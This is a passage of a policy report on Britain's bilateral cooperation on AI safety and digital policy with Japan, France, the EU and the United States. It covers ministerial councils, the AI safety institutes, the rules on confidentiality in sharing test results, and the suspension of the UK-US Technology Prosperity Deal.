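Britain and Japan launched the partnership on 7 December 2022. It has four pillars:

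- digital infrastructure and technologies, which covers telecoms, semiconductors, cyber resilience and AI;
- data, mainly the rules for sending it across borders;
- digital regulation and standards, including online safety;
- digital transformation, which means better digital services in government.

AI therefore has no pillar of its own. Three Japanese ministries share the work, while DSIT did all of it on the British side.

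Ministers held the second council on 16 January 2024 and the third on 22 January 2025, both online. The governments presumably count the launch as the first. The table shows who attended, according to two accounts from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcomes of the Ministerial council of the Japan-UK Digital Partnership* (2024) and *Outcomes of the Third Ministerial Council of the Japan-UK Digital Partnership* (2025).

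| Department | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, internal affairs | Koichi Watanabe, State Minister | Masashi Adachi, State Minister |
| Japan, economy | Ryosuke Kozuki, State Minister | Yuichiro Koga, State Minister |
| Japan, Digital Agency | Shin Tsuchida, Parliamentary Vice-Minister | Nobuchiyo Kishi, Parliamentary Vice-Minister |
| UK, DSIT | Saqib Bhatti, Parliamentary Under-Secretary | Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, Parliamentary Under-Secretary |

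A Japanese state minister is the deputy to a cabinet minister, and a parliamentary vice-minister ranks a step lower. Bhatti and Jones held the same junior rank as Narayan did when he signed the memorandum with Australia. No cabinet minister attended either council.

None of the eight attended both meetings, and Britain's governing party changed between them. Any continuity must therefore come from the officials and the published statements.

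### What happened to the AI commitments

UK and Japanese ministers made four points about AI in January 2024, mostly about work the two countries were already doing in larger groups. In the UK government's *UK-Japan Digital Partnership* (2024), they praised the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 had drawn up principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and committed to promoting it to others. They also welcomed the results of the Bletchley summit. The only bilateral point was a promise to work together so that developers build security into AI models from the start and maintain it throughout a model's life.

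Japan's internal affairs ministry, however, summarised that promise as work on the "safety" of models. Protecting a model from attackers is different from making sure that it does no harm, so officials in London and Tokyo may not have meant quite the same thing, though the wording may differ only because of translation.

The most specific AI project came under the data pillar. Officials planned to gather evidence in certain industries on how barriers to sending data abroad affect the development and use of AI. They wanted to start as early as possible in 2024.

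A year later the ministers said more about safety. In the UK government's *UK-Japan Digital Partnership* (2025), they reported that both countries had taken part in an international joint test of AI safety before the institutes' network launched in November 2024. They called the two institutes' relationship "strong and enduring", although Japan had opened its institute only in February 2024. For the coming year, the two sides agreed to "continue to scope opportunities for collaboration", including on testing and on international norms for frontier models, but this did not commit them to carrying out any tests.

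The table traces each subject from one statement to the next.

| Subject | January 2024 | January 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | Promote it to governments and developers | Both countries had committed to a group of supporters in May 2024 | Partly completed; no further mention of the code of conduct |
| Secure design of AI models | Work on it together | Absent from the AI passage; British officials had briefed Japan on AI cybersecurity in a separate dialogue | Moved elsewhere |
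| Data flows for AI | Start a joint project in 2024 | No mention | Dropped, or finished without a report |
| Compatible rules for AI | Recognise that they matter | Continue policy exchanges | Repeated |
| Joint testing | No mention | One international exercise done; look for more | New |
| AI research and computing | No mention | Look for joint projects and share infrastructure | New |

The data project is the clearest loss. In 2025 the ministers again discussed barriers to data transfers, but they did not report whether anyone had studied how those barriers affect AI. The best result, the joint test, was not among the tasks set in January 2024. The institutes ran it with other countries, and the ministers recorded it afterwards.

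The partnership did better with narrower subjects. In January 2024 officials planned a semiconductor workshop for that quarter, and a roundtable took place in March. The ministers also wanted the two countries to recognise each other's security schemes for internet-connected products, so that manufacturers would not have to prove compliance twice, and they raised this again in 2025. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日英科学技術協力合同委が東京で13回目 初めて閣僚級が出席、量子・AIなど15分野の協力を列挙* that the governments signed a memorandum of cooperation on mutual recognition in November 2025 and put it into operation in January 2026.

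The council was not solely responsible for the result, because officials also discussed the subject in a separate cyber dialogue. But the case is a good example of how the format is supposed to work. Two consecutive statements set the same modest task, and a result followed. Each country already had its own scheme for such products, which helped officials know exactly what they had to match. Britain and Japan have no comparable pair of schemes for frontier AI models, and it is much harder to establish that "safe and trustworthy" development has been achieved.

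### No sign of a fourth council

The council's fourth meeting was due in about January 2026, judging by the earlier interval. Neither government appears to have published a statement from it, so it probably has not taken place. But the governments have not abolished the council. On 14 June 2026 the two prime ministers named the "Ministerial Digital Council" among the dialogues through which they would deepen cooperation, in the *Japan-UK Joint Declaration on Economic Security Cooperation*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

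Five weeks later Burnham split the work of DSIT, the only British department on the council, among three other departments. The Government Digital Service, which works with Japan on the fourth pillar, went to the culture department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. If the council meets again with the same four pillars, Britain may have to send as many ministers as Japan.

Japan held the fourth meeting of a similarly named council with the EU, the Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council, in Brussels on 5 May 2026. Two Japanese cabinet ministers and Henna Virkkunen chaired it jointly, according to *Results of the fourth meeting of the Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The lapse with Britain therefore does not mean that Japan has lost interest in such councils.

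Britain has also continued talks with South Korea. Narayan led the British side at the second UK-Korea Digital Partnership Forum in Seoul on 16 December 2025, opposite a Korean vice-minister. That forum also had four pillars. In the UK government's *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum* (2025), the two sides said their institutes would develop "joint initiatives to address emerging AI safety and security risks", though the document also covered a trade mission of five British AI companies.

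The AI work with Japan has moved into other channels. On the day of the economic security declaration, Keir Starmer and Sanae Takaichi also signed the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, a non-binding text published by the UK government. It leaves further work to ministers and officials. The two institutes will cooperate more closely on the science of evaluation through their international network, and the governments will establish "a high-level dialogue on AI". The prime ministers did not say who would attend the dialogue, how often it would meet or whether it would publish anything. In *The UK and Japan launch a Frontier Technology Partnership*, the trade association techUK says it expects dialogues, councils and joint programmes to settle the detail.

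The UK-Japan joint committee on science and technology, one of these bodies, held its thirteenth meeting in Tokyo on 9 October 2026. It operates under a 1994 agreement and normally meets about every two years. Officials chaired the meeting, and ministers from both countries joined the final session for the first time. The ministers heard a summary of the discussion and set the direction for further work. The accompanying fact sheet covers fifteen fields, of which four are priorities: quantum technology, AI and computing, space, and research security. On AI, 春夏冬 reports that the institutes are to cooperate further on evaluating models and sharing information. The committee will meet again in Britain in 2027, sooner than usual, to check on progress.

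This is the nearest thing to a fourth council. The ministers were more senior, since Japan sent two from its cabinet, but they were responsible for science policy and for education and science, not for the three departments in the Digital Partnership. Chris McDonald, who heard the report on AI testing for Britain, was a minister at BIST. He was therefore not in charge of the AI Security Institute, which does the testing and belongs to the Cabinet Office.

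Officials have continued to meet without a council. Japanese and British diplomats chaired a cyber dialogue in Tokyo in February 2026, according to *The 9th Japan-UK Cyber Dialogue* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 4 November, Corin Robertson, Britain's next ambassador to Japan, called for closer cooperation on AI and semiconductors. In the Jiji Press report, *Next British Envoy to Japan Calls for Stronger Cooperation on AI* (2026), she links the bilateral work to new industries and economic growth, and mentions the safe use of AI only in connection with Britain's G20 presidency.

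### When foreign and defence ministers meet

Foreign ministers have far wider agendas than digital ministers, and their talks can leave out AI altogether. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, met her Japanese counterpart, Toshimitsu Motegi, in Tokyo on 20 April 2026 for their countries' tenth Strategic Dialogue. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *Japan-UK Foreign Ministers’ Strategic Dialogue 2026* (2026), covers a new fighter aircraft, Ukraine, Iran, North Korea and reform of the UN Security Council, but does not mention AI. The most closely related passages are a sentence on "scientific and technological cooperation" to support growth and another on the two countries' cyber partnership.

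The two governments were still interested in AI. Less than two months later, their prime ministers put it first on the list of technologies in the Frontier Technology Partnership. The foreign ministers had evidently left it to others, and a change of minister made no obvious difference. When Cooper's successor, Ed Miliband, first met Motegi in July, they discussed the fighter, North Korea and Ukraine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, Britain Vow to Strengthen Security Cooperation*.

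AI received slightly more attention at the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN), a regular meeting of the two countries' foreign and defence ministers. Cooper and the defence secretary, John Healey, hosted Richard Marles and Penny Wong in London on 10 June 2026. One of the 73 paragraphs in the Australian government's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026) is about AI. In it, the ministers promised to work more closely on "AI safety and security science", new risks and ways to test models, partly under the memorandum that Narayan and Charlton had signed sixteen days earlier. They also mentioned harm that people suffer online through AI. The statement's only other reference to AI is to algorithms that help a patrol aircraft process undersea data, a military project that has little to do with safety.

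That single paragraph still has some value. Two junior ministers signed the memorandum, and four of the most senior ministers in the two governments have now endorsed it, so an official who needs help from a defence or foreign ministry can point to their statement. But the ministers gave nobody a task or a deadline on AI, whereas on economic security they asked officials to develop a workplan and named an annual dialogue to carry the work forward.

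### What a regular meeting adds

The digital councils gave AI more space than AUKMIN did. In January 2025 the ministers devoted about 25 paragraphs to the four pillars. Three of these were about AI, a much larger share than at AUKMIN, but only one dealt with AI safety, describing the work of the safety institutes. The meeting also covered telecoms, chips, privacy and cloud services.

Even so, a paragraph every year has an advantage over a longer text that nobody revisits. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, they did not report what the first two years had achieved. The British and Japanese ministers did report a joint test, and because they had published their earlier plans, anyone could see that they left out the data project in 2025. A council makes such comparisons possible but does not force ministers to explain the gaps. A short list of last year's tasks,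 with a note on each, would fix this with almost no extra work.

The deadlines are also weaker than they look, because a council can only hold people to them if it meets, and no rule seems to have obliged the British and Japanese ministers to hold a fourth session. The ministers' rank may have contributed to the lapse, since a video call between deputies is easy to postpone. Perhaps more important, the prime ministers had started making technology agreements themselves in 2026, and officials have limited time to prepare meetings.

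A dialogue on AI alone would not have to share its agenda with other subjects. Japan seems to favour this approach, because it agreed to set up a similar high-level dialogue with Germany on 28 October 2026, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. This format is probably better for AI safety, provided that the institutes attend and the governments publish what they decide. Chips, supply chains and the use of AI in science could still fill the meeting, since Starmer and Takaichi included all three among their AI priorities. A fixed agenda item on testing, with a named official from each institute to report on it, would do more for safety than calling the meeting an AI dialogue.

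## Talks with France and the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds France and the European Commission and limits what they can agree with Britain. Niestadt (2026), in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans harmful practices and leaves minimal-risk systems largely alone. Britain has no comparable law and regulates AI according to where people use it. A private member's bill to create a central British AI authority had made little progress by March 2026, a year after its introduction.

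### What each side can agree

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the European AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through the AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

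The EU AI Act's rules apply directly in France, so no French minister can promise that the AI Office will accept a British test as proof of compliance. French ministers can offer research, staff and joint testing, and they can discuss intelligence matters, which the Commission is poorly placed to do. The Commission can discuss how it enforces the Act and which technical standards it relies on.

Cooperation is much easier when both sides have a law, as in online safety. In May 2024 the Commission's digital department signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Both enforce laws on online platforms, and they planned joint training, expert dialogues and studies on subjects such as the protection of minors, according to Niestadt. The AI Office has no such counterpart in Britain, because UK AISI does not enforce any law.

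Britain no longer has a vote on the Act, but it can still influence how companies comply with it. As Niestadt notes, the two sides cooperate on AI standards through CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. Britain's national standards body is still a member of both, so British experts help to write their standards, which companies can use to show that they meet some of the Act's requirements.

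### France: research first, then the institutes

Michelle Donelan met Sylvie Retailleau, the French minister for higher education and research, in London on 29 February 2024. They announced a partnership between the UK AI Safety Institute and Inria, the French computing research institute. The UK institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* describes the aim as advancing AI safety research. The UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024) also claims that the partnership brings France into a network that collaborates on safety testing. The narrower description, which mentions only research, is probably more accurate because Inria is a research institute and not a government testing body.

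The press release also lists the US institute among those with which Britain had "already agreed" similar partnerships, although Donelan did not sign the American memorandum until a month later. "Partnership" in such announcements may therefore mean little more than a shared intention. The ministers also announced £800,000 that day for joint British-French bids for research grants, but the press release does not earmark any of it for AI safety.

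At the same meeting, the ministers endorsed a broader text, the UK and French governments' *Joint Declaration for cooperation over Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). It does not mention AI. It creates a science committee that meets every two years, alternately in Britain and France, so the second meeting was due in France around February 2026. The committee's first agenda included AI, hydrogen, space observation and research security. But the committee meets too rarely to be of much use for following frontier models, because developers release several generations of them between meetings.

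Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Emmanuel Macron met in Downing Street on 10 July 2025 and promised to "lead Europe on safely harnessing AI", according to the UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration* (2025). The promise appears in the section on growth, in a sentence that is otherwise about supercomputers, business incubators and universities. In the section on defence, the leaders said they would address emerging threats while making use of AI. They named neither country's AI institute.

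DG Trésor (2025), the treasury directorate of the French economy ministry, gives more detail in a newsletter from that summer. It reports several agreements linked to the summit:

- **AI safety:** a partnership between INESIA, the French institute, and UK AISI.
- **Research:** a joint laboratory for Imperial College London and the French research organisation CNRS, a joint AI research centre for University College London and Inria, and a joint AI institute for Oxford, Cambridge and universities in the Paris region.
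- **Computing:** a partnership between the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's national agency for high-performance computing.
- **Public services:** a partnership between the two governments' digital services on the use of AI.

Only the first of these is specifically about safety, although the university centres may study it too. France had set up INESIA in early 2025 by linking existing public bodies, including Inria, so the institutes were probably building on the 2024 partnership. They made their cooperation official five months after Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Twycross (2025), a British culture minister, attributed that refusal partly to the declaration's weak treatment of national security.

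However, DG Trésor does not say what INESIA and UK AISI do together, and it gives no budget or duration. The institutes may have a detailed plan that they have not published, or they may only have agreed to keep talking. The same newsletter describes the Alignment Project, a British-led research programme on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and lists the Canadian institute as a partner but no French body. In mid-2025, UK AISI therefore had a visible joint project with Canada and only a formal relationship with France, though the French partnership was new and may have developed since.

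### The channels between Britain and the EU

Britain and the EU do not appear to have a dedicated ministerial dialogue on AI safety. Niestadt's survey of their digital cooperation does not list one, and neither do the minutes of their main ministerial council or the Common Understanding from their 2025 summit. The two sides have several other channels, some of which touch on AI.

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed most of the UK's relationship with the EU since Brexit, has a Partnership Council where ministers and commissioners meet. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, chaired its fourth meeting in London on 2 February 2026. The ninety-minute meeting was the first since May 2024. The UK government's *Minutes of the fourth meeting of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement Partnership* (2026) record discussion of seed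 potatoes, steel and mackerel but do not mention AI. A specialised committee under the same agreement deals with digital trade, which is a separate subject from AI safety.

Talks on cybersecurity are better organised because the agreement has specific provisions on it. Officials held their third annual cyber dialogue in Brussels on 9 and 10 December 2025, according to the UK government's *The third UK-EU Cyber Dialogue took place in Brussels* (2025). At the Partnership Council two months later, Britain proposed joining an EU group of cyber authorities and working with the EU's cybersecurity agency to share more information on threats. The EU was willing to discuss the principles. Hacking is one of the main dangers of frontier models, so this cooperation could be a practical way to exchange warnings about AI-assisted attacks. It would be much less useful for other risks, such as models that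 help people make biological weapons.

British and EU leaders restarted regular summits in London on 19 May 2025. The Common Understanding they reached, set out in the UK government's *UK-EU Summit* (2025), has 61 paragraphs on subjects from fishing to touring artists, but none on AI. A separate Security and Defence Partnership includes a promise, quoted by techUK, to exchange views on international efforts to govern the responsible use of AI in security. The promise covers how armed forces and security services use AI, and only indirectly whether a company's new model is safe.

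DG Trésor reports that the two sides also agreed at the summit to start a digital dialogue between DSIT and the Commission, with an agenda still to be decided. In July Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that senior officials would hold the first meeting "in the coming months", according to techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). Neither side appears to have published a record of a meeting. A meeting of officials would not count as a ministerial dialogue as defined here.

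The second summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026, produced a more ambitious plan. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), the leaders agreed on steps to deepen cooperation. One is a Digital Partnership, which both sides intend to launch early in 2027, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. The techUK article quotes the leaders' list of areas that the partnership "could cover", including AI security and safety. *Britain, EU agree to launch a digital partnership* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, omits the "could" and presents AI's inclusion as settled. AI will probably be included, since both sides chose to name it, but the wording does not guarantee this.

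The paragraph techUK quotes also doesn't say which ministers would meet or how often. The leaders did agree to review progress on supply chains every four months. As with Japan, Britain may need to send several ministers, because AI, telecoms, quantum technology and online safety are now split between departments.

Niestadt says that the AI Office and UK AISI collaborate on AI safety internationally, and that the EU and Britain have both contributed to international safety reports and to shared approaches for measuring advanced AI. She does not mention an agreement between the two bodies, so most of their contact may take place in larger groups, where they cannot easily discuss confidential findings about a particular company.

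| Channel | Who meets | Latest published step | AI safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership Council | Ministers and commissioners | Meeting of 2 February 2026 | None in the minutes |
| Cyber dialogue | Officials | Meeting of 9–10 December 2025; next one planned for London in 2026 | Indirect, through cyber threats |
| Security and Defence Partnership | Depends on the subject | Agreed in May 2025 | Responsible use of AI in security |
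| Digital dialogue | Senior officials | Announced in July 2025 | Agenda undecided that summer |
| Digital Partnership | Not announced | Launch planned for early 2027 | Possible subject |
| AI Office and UK AISI | Technical staff | Cooperation reported in March 2026 | Yes, mainly in international groups |

### What Canada agreed with the EU

Canada already has the kind of arrangement with the EU that Britain is planning. Evan Solomon and Henna Virkkunen chaired the first meeting of the Canada-EU Digital Partnership Council in Montreal on 8 December 2025, the day before Solomon signed the digital memorandum with Britain. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) has 24 points, most of them about research, computing, semiconductors, digital identity and business use of AI.

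Two of the points are about AI safety. The Canadian institute and the AI Office will deepen their work together and may later agree on "more detailed cooperation" on safety research. They will also continue to take part in the institutes' network. This is a modest result for a whole council, but it gives officials in both bodies a public mandate to work together directly. UK AISI and the AI Office don't appear to have one.

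Canada and the EU also planned exploratory talks on recognising each other's conformity assessments for products that use AI. These assessments check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. If the talks succeeded, a manufacturer might need only one assessment for both markets. This would help a medical device maker more than a frontier developer, because the AI Act does not require conformity assessments for general-purpose models. Canada and the EU can build on a protocol in their existing trade agreement. Britain's agreement with the EU has no general equivalent, so similar talks between them would have less to build on.

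*EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), adds that Solomon and Virkkunen signed a memorandum on AI. In the joint statement, this memorandum is the basis for exchanging information on AI standards and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

Like Britain, Canada had no general AI law in December 2025, so a country evidently doesn't need its own version of the AI Act to get a council with the Commission. Britain's lack of a council may be due more to the slow repair of relations after Brexit. The British and EU negotiators could copy the sentence on the institutes, since UK AISI is at least as useful a partner as the Canadian institute.

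### One model in London and Brussels

If an American company were about to release a new frontier model in both Britain and the EU, any early access it gave UK AISI would be voluntary. Such access usually rests on an understanding with the company. For example, Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI provides for closer information sharing between the company and the institute, according to DG Trésor.

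Under the AI Act, the company usually tests the model itself and supplies documents. It doesn't have to send every model to the AI Office. But the Commission can demand access and run its own evaluation if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. This example assumes that it does so, and that both bodies now hold confidential information about the same model.

On the British side, the company's agreement with UK AISI determines most of what the institute can pass on. English law also protects information given in confidence. A journalist who requested the company's material under the Freedom of Information Act would probably not get it, because the Act exempts information whose release would be a breach of confidence the company could sue over.

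Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information that it obtains while enforcing the Act. The EU treaties also bind Commission officials to professional secrecy. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if it has an adequate confidentiality arrangement with them. Britain and the EU do not appear to have published such an arrangement for AI. Even if they had, UK AISI might not qualify, since it is not a regulator.

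| Information | From UK AISI to the AI Office | From the AI Office to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Yes | Yes |
| Testing methods that the body developed itself | Yes, unless they are too dangerous to circulate | Yes, with the same exception |
| Unpublished results for this model | Only if the company's agreement allows it or the company consents | Probably only with the company's consent |
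| The company's source code and technical documents | Same as for unpublished results | Probably only with the company's consent |
| Classified findings | Under the 2021 UK-EU agreement on classified information | Under the same agreement |

Personal data is a smaller obstacle. A record of conversations between testers and the model might contain it, but the Commission renewed its decisions on British data protection in December 2025, so personal data can keep moving freely from the EU to Britain until 27 December 2031, as Niestadt explains. The decisions do not cover trade secrets, which are what the company will mostly want to protect.

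If UK AISI found that a simple trick makes the model write working code for attacks on hospitals, it could tell the company at once. Without the company's consent, it might be unable to tell the AI Office which model is affected or how the trick works. It could instead share a general method for finding such weaknesses, and the AI Office could run the test with its own access. This would be slower and would duplicate some work, but UK AISI would not have to reveal anything about the company.

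If the AI Office made the discovery first, it would be slightly freer to share it. Article 78 does not prevent the Commission from issuing warnings that it has a right or duty to issue, including across borders. So it could probably alert Britain to an immediate danger, though perhaps without the technical details that UK AISI would need to reproduce the problem.

The simplest solution is for the company to agree in advance that both bodies can see the results. Many companies would hesitate, because the Commission could then use a bad result from a voluntary test to help justify a very large fine. If Britain insisted on sharing everything, some developers might stop giving UK AISI early access, which it has no power to compel. UK AISI would also need consent to share the results with INESIA, but a company might give it more readily because INESIA cannot impose fines.

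A narrower agreement is more likely to succeed. Companies could consent to the sharing of findings about a short list of severe dangers, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and keep everything else confidential. The planned Digital Partnership would be a natural place to draft a standard clause for this. Britain and the EU could add a confidentiality arrangement that expressly covers UK AISI, but their lawyers would first have to settle whether Article 78 allows one with a body that is not a regulator.

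## Cooperation with the United States since 2025

Britain's cooperation with the United States, unlike that with the EU, is not complicated by a law that binds only one side, but it depends almost entirely on what the two governments want at the time. The AI safety memorandum of April 2024 is therefore a good test of whether a non-binding agreement can outlast a change of policy. Both parties in government when it was signed lost power within ten months, the Conservatives in July 2024 and the Democrats in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the White House.

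### From "safety" to "secure innovation"

The UK and US institutes both changed their names in 2025. The two governments' joint documents in 2024 were about AI safety. In September 2025 they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the White House published in full and which gave the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". Under the deal, the institutes would work towards best practices in measuring AI models and developing standards for them, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange talent.

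The new list omits the joint test planned in 2024 and the general promise to share information. The word "safety" appears only once in the document, in a passage on nuclear energy.

The purpose of the work changed more than the tasks did. Whatever its mission, an institute has to measure a model's capabilities to find out whether the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The mission matters more when the tests show that it could. Officials with a safety mission would probably want the developer to fix the model or delay its release, while officials with a mission to promote innovation might worry more about slowing the industry down. The two governments wanted both safety and innovation, since they intended to use their expertise in evaluation "to enable adoption and advance our collective security".

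The American side was open about the change. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. In the same announcement, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the deal as a way to export American technology and "pro-innovation policies".

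### What the two governments signed

Trump and Keir Starmer signed the deal, a memorandum on AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology, at Chequers on 18 September 2025. The AI part has eight items, and the partnership between the institutes comes last, after joint research in medicine and biotechnology, AI models for space missions, workforce training, and exports of chips, data centres and models. But the White House put the institutes first in its own summary, so their place in the memorandum is weak evidence of their priority.

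The investments announced alongside the UK-US tech deal attracted more attention than testing. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a total of £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

The two governments also planned a ministerial working group, which would meet within six months to set priorities and oversee the work, and formal talks within twelve months and every year after that. Both periods begin only when the deal becomes "operative". The governments tied that to "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, their trade agreement of May 2025, so the timetable for AI depended on talks about tariffs and food.

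Either government can leave the deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. The deal does not commit either government to spend money. Both said they did not intend it to affect their existing agreements, so it left the 2024 memorandum on AI safety in place.

### Why the United States suspended the deal

On 11 December 2025 DSIT (2025) described the deal as "already delivering" and said it had helped secure more than £24 billion of private investment in November. Five days later Kratsios said on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). A British spokesperson replied that the government looked forward to resuming work as quickly as possible.

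Kratsios cited Section III of the deal, according to China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). That section contains a condition about trade, which British ministers had accepted three months earlier. The condition allowed the United States to stop the work without giving notice that it was leaving the deal.

The reported complaints were about British rules on food, industrial goods and digital services. Britain had agreed to let in 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year duty-free but had not accepted American food standards, according to Liberal.gr's Greek summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Kirkwood also lists online safety rules and digital taxes. None of these complaints concerns how the two countries test frontier models. The clause on the institutes was in the same document as everything else, so it was halted with the rest.

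Officials who want to protect technical cooperation should probably keep it out of trade agreements. Including it in a large deal brings more publicity and the backing of national leaders, but gives the other side a reason to interrupt the work over an unrelated issue. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum has no trade condition. If the two governments had replaced that memorandum with the 2025 deal, the institutes would by Christmas have had no current agreement to work under.

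### A partial restart

In January 2026, Starmer's trade envoy, Varun Chandra, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met at Davos and decided to restart the nuclear part of the deal. The Financial Times reported on 25 February that officials were also discussing a joint summit on fusion, though Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The newspaper's sources said the AI and quantum computing parts were not moving forward, according to *СМИ* (2026) by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

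Fusion has produced the clearest results since then. Britain and the United States planned to sign two agreements at a summit in London on 14 September, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Under one, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and a laboratory in Princeton would use AI and supercomputers together in fusion research. The other is a joint statement on regulation. The department did not present either agreement as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, though the deal covers both subjects.

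On 27 October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial. Talks remained stuck on online safety and Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The United States had threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that introduce such taxes. Burnham's government was willing to discuss the tax but wanted to keep it until there was a global replacement. Companies had abandoned some of the investment pledges linked to the deal.

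Neither government appears to have published a record of a meeting of the ministerial working group. It was also unclear by June 2026 which parts of the American deal were working. That month Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, nevertheless suggested a similar technology partnership with the EU, according to Martuscelli (2026) in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*.

### The defence AI partnership

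On 22 September 2026, before his first meeting with Trump, Burnham announced the start of work on an "AI and Autonomy" partnership. It brings together the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in the British Ministry of Defence and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). According to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the two bodies will speed up the delivery of systems that both countries' forces can use together. These systems should help Britain detect threats to its critical infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space", and deter attackers. The work builds on AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States.

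The two governments had settled little beyond that. Burnham told the UN that evening that they were "developing" the partnership but gave no further detail (Stan, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*, 2026). By the next day, the British government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

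The partnership is not cooperation on AI safety, but the two are easy to confuse because the government mentioned using AI responsibly when it announced the partnership. The table lists the partnership alongside the work of the two institutes.

| | Defence AI partnership | Partnership between the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce; Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | UK AISI; CAISI |
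| Source of the danger | Hostile states and other attackers | The model itself, or people who misuse it |
| What officials do with AI | Put it into service | Test it |
| A good result | They detect or deter an attack | They find a fault or a dangerous capability before it does harm |

Suppose the navy uses an AI system to watch for ships that might cut an undersea cable. The defence question is whether the system spots the right ship in time. A safety researcher would ask whether an enemy could fool it with false sensor data, whether it might treat a fishing boat as hostile, and whether an officer could overrule it. A system could be very good at spotting the right ship in time and still do badly on these safety questions.

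Military AI work has some overlap with safety research, since armed forces also need reliable systems. Business Quarter argues that such systems need clear operating limits, resistance to manipulation and defined human oversight, which safety researchers also study. But the British taskforce was set up to deploy AI quickly. According to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*, it reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, and has early priorities that include automated planning and swarms of AI-enabled machines. The taskforce could still test its systems thoroughly, but more military AI in service means more systems that can go wrong, so the partnership may create more work for safety researchers without helping them do it.

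### The American case against international control

A few hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Trump gave his reasons there for rejecting a "globalist scheme" to control AI. His main reason was economic, as he expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and will not "stifle growth", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also sees AI development as a race. The day before, he had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and added that America was ahead of China and that he would keep it there, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

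The US government accepts some oversight of AI. Trump told the assembly that the United States would watch the technology closely through its Department of Justice and lead "safely and responsibly". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has argued that the country must not fall behind but should keep the ability to intervene. In the administration's view, then, Americans should supervise American companies, and an international body would mostly slow down the leading country.

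Trump also dismissed the warnings, comparing people who fear AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

The argument about China is the most serious. If the United States accepted limits and China secretly ignored them, America would lose its lead and the world would be no safer. An institution that could check compliance would answer part of this objection. That same day, the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating one that could set standards and "enable verification", according to Karadeglija. But nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably detect a secret training run, so American scepticism is reasonable on this point.

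The climate comparison is much weaker. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* points out that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind did not predict that everyone would die. Also, some of the people now calling for a slowdown run American AI companies that stand to lose money from it.

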